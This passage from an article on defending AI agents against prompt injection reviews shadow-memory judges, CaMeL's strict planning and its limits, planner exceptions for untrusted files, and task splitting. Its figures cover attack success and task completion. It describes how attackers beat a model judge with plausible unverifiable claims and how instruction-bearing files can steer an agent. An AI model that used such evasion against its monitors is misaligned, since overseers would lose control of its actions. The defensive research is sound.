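The shadow memory system of Wang and colleagues checks each of the agent's actions against a running security summary, to catch steps that look harmless individually but are harmful together. It doesn't keep hostile text away from the agent. One component updates the summary, recording for example that a file is confidential or that a recipient works for another company, and a judge decides whether to block the action. Both use the same small model, Qwen3-4B.

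A judge that reread the whole history before each action would have more and more text to process. The summary keeps the cost down, adding about 7,000 tokens per task compared with 12,900 for a judge that read the full history. Training had a large effect on accuracy:

| Design | Attack success rate | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, trained judge | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Shadow memory, no training | 0.0% | 0.0% |
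| Shadow memory, only the judge trained | 12.5% | 88.9% |
| Shadow memory, both components trained | 8.3% | 94.4% |

The untrained version stopped every attack by blocking everything. The best result, 94.4%, comes from a test with only 18 legitimate tasks, of which the agent completed 17. The trained system reduced the success rate of a multi-turn prompt injection attack to zero on three models and lowered their utility by at most 2.7 percentage points.

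Shadow memory offers no guarantee like CaMeL's, because the judge is a model that an attacker can also try to persuade. When a strong automated attacker could read the summary and the judge's reasons, its success rate rose to 25.0%. The judge was vulnerable to plausible explanations it could not check, such as a claim that a file was an outdated copy. The attacks in the first test averaged 3.4 turns and never exceeded 24, so that test provides little evidence about tasks with hundreds of steps.

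### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A strict separation between instructions and data works well when the user's request contains enough information to plan the task. The assistant can plan how to send Bob a document without reading the notes, because it needs only two values from them. But if a user asks a coding agent to install a program by following its manual, the agent can't know the steps until it reads the manual. Blocking the manual's influence on the agent's actions would also prevent it from doing the job.

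Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policies on a task that told the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly. The planner wrote a program that could call any tool the file named. The plan was fixed in advance, as CaMeL requires, but whoever wrote the file could still control the agent. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it also blocked legitimate tasks.

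Before Garby and colleagues' own agent reads any untrusted data, its planner can make an explicit exception for a particular use of that data, such as taking a payment amount from a file. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had changed the file. The agent could not have done the task unless the planner allowed this use of the file.

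Agents that operate a screen face a similar difficulty, because they can't predict what each click will bring up. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planner write a long program that covers the possibilities in advance. The planner produced about three times as many output tokens as all the screen-reading components combined.

Some tasks can be divided so that the agent reads freely at one stage and acts at another. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the web without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It could use what it found on the web to analyse a company's records, but it couldn't send the records to anyone. Dividing the task doesn't work for an assistant that has to answer strangers' emails using the contents of a private inbox. Meta's rule would require a person to check those replies.
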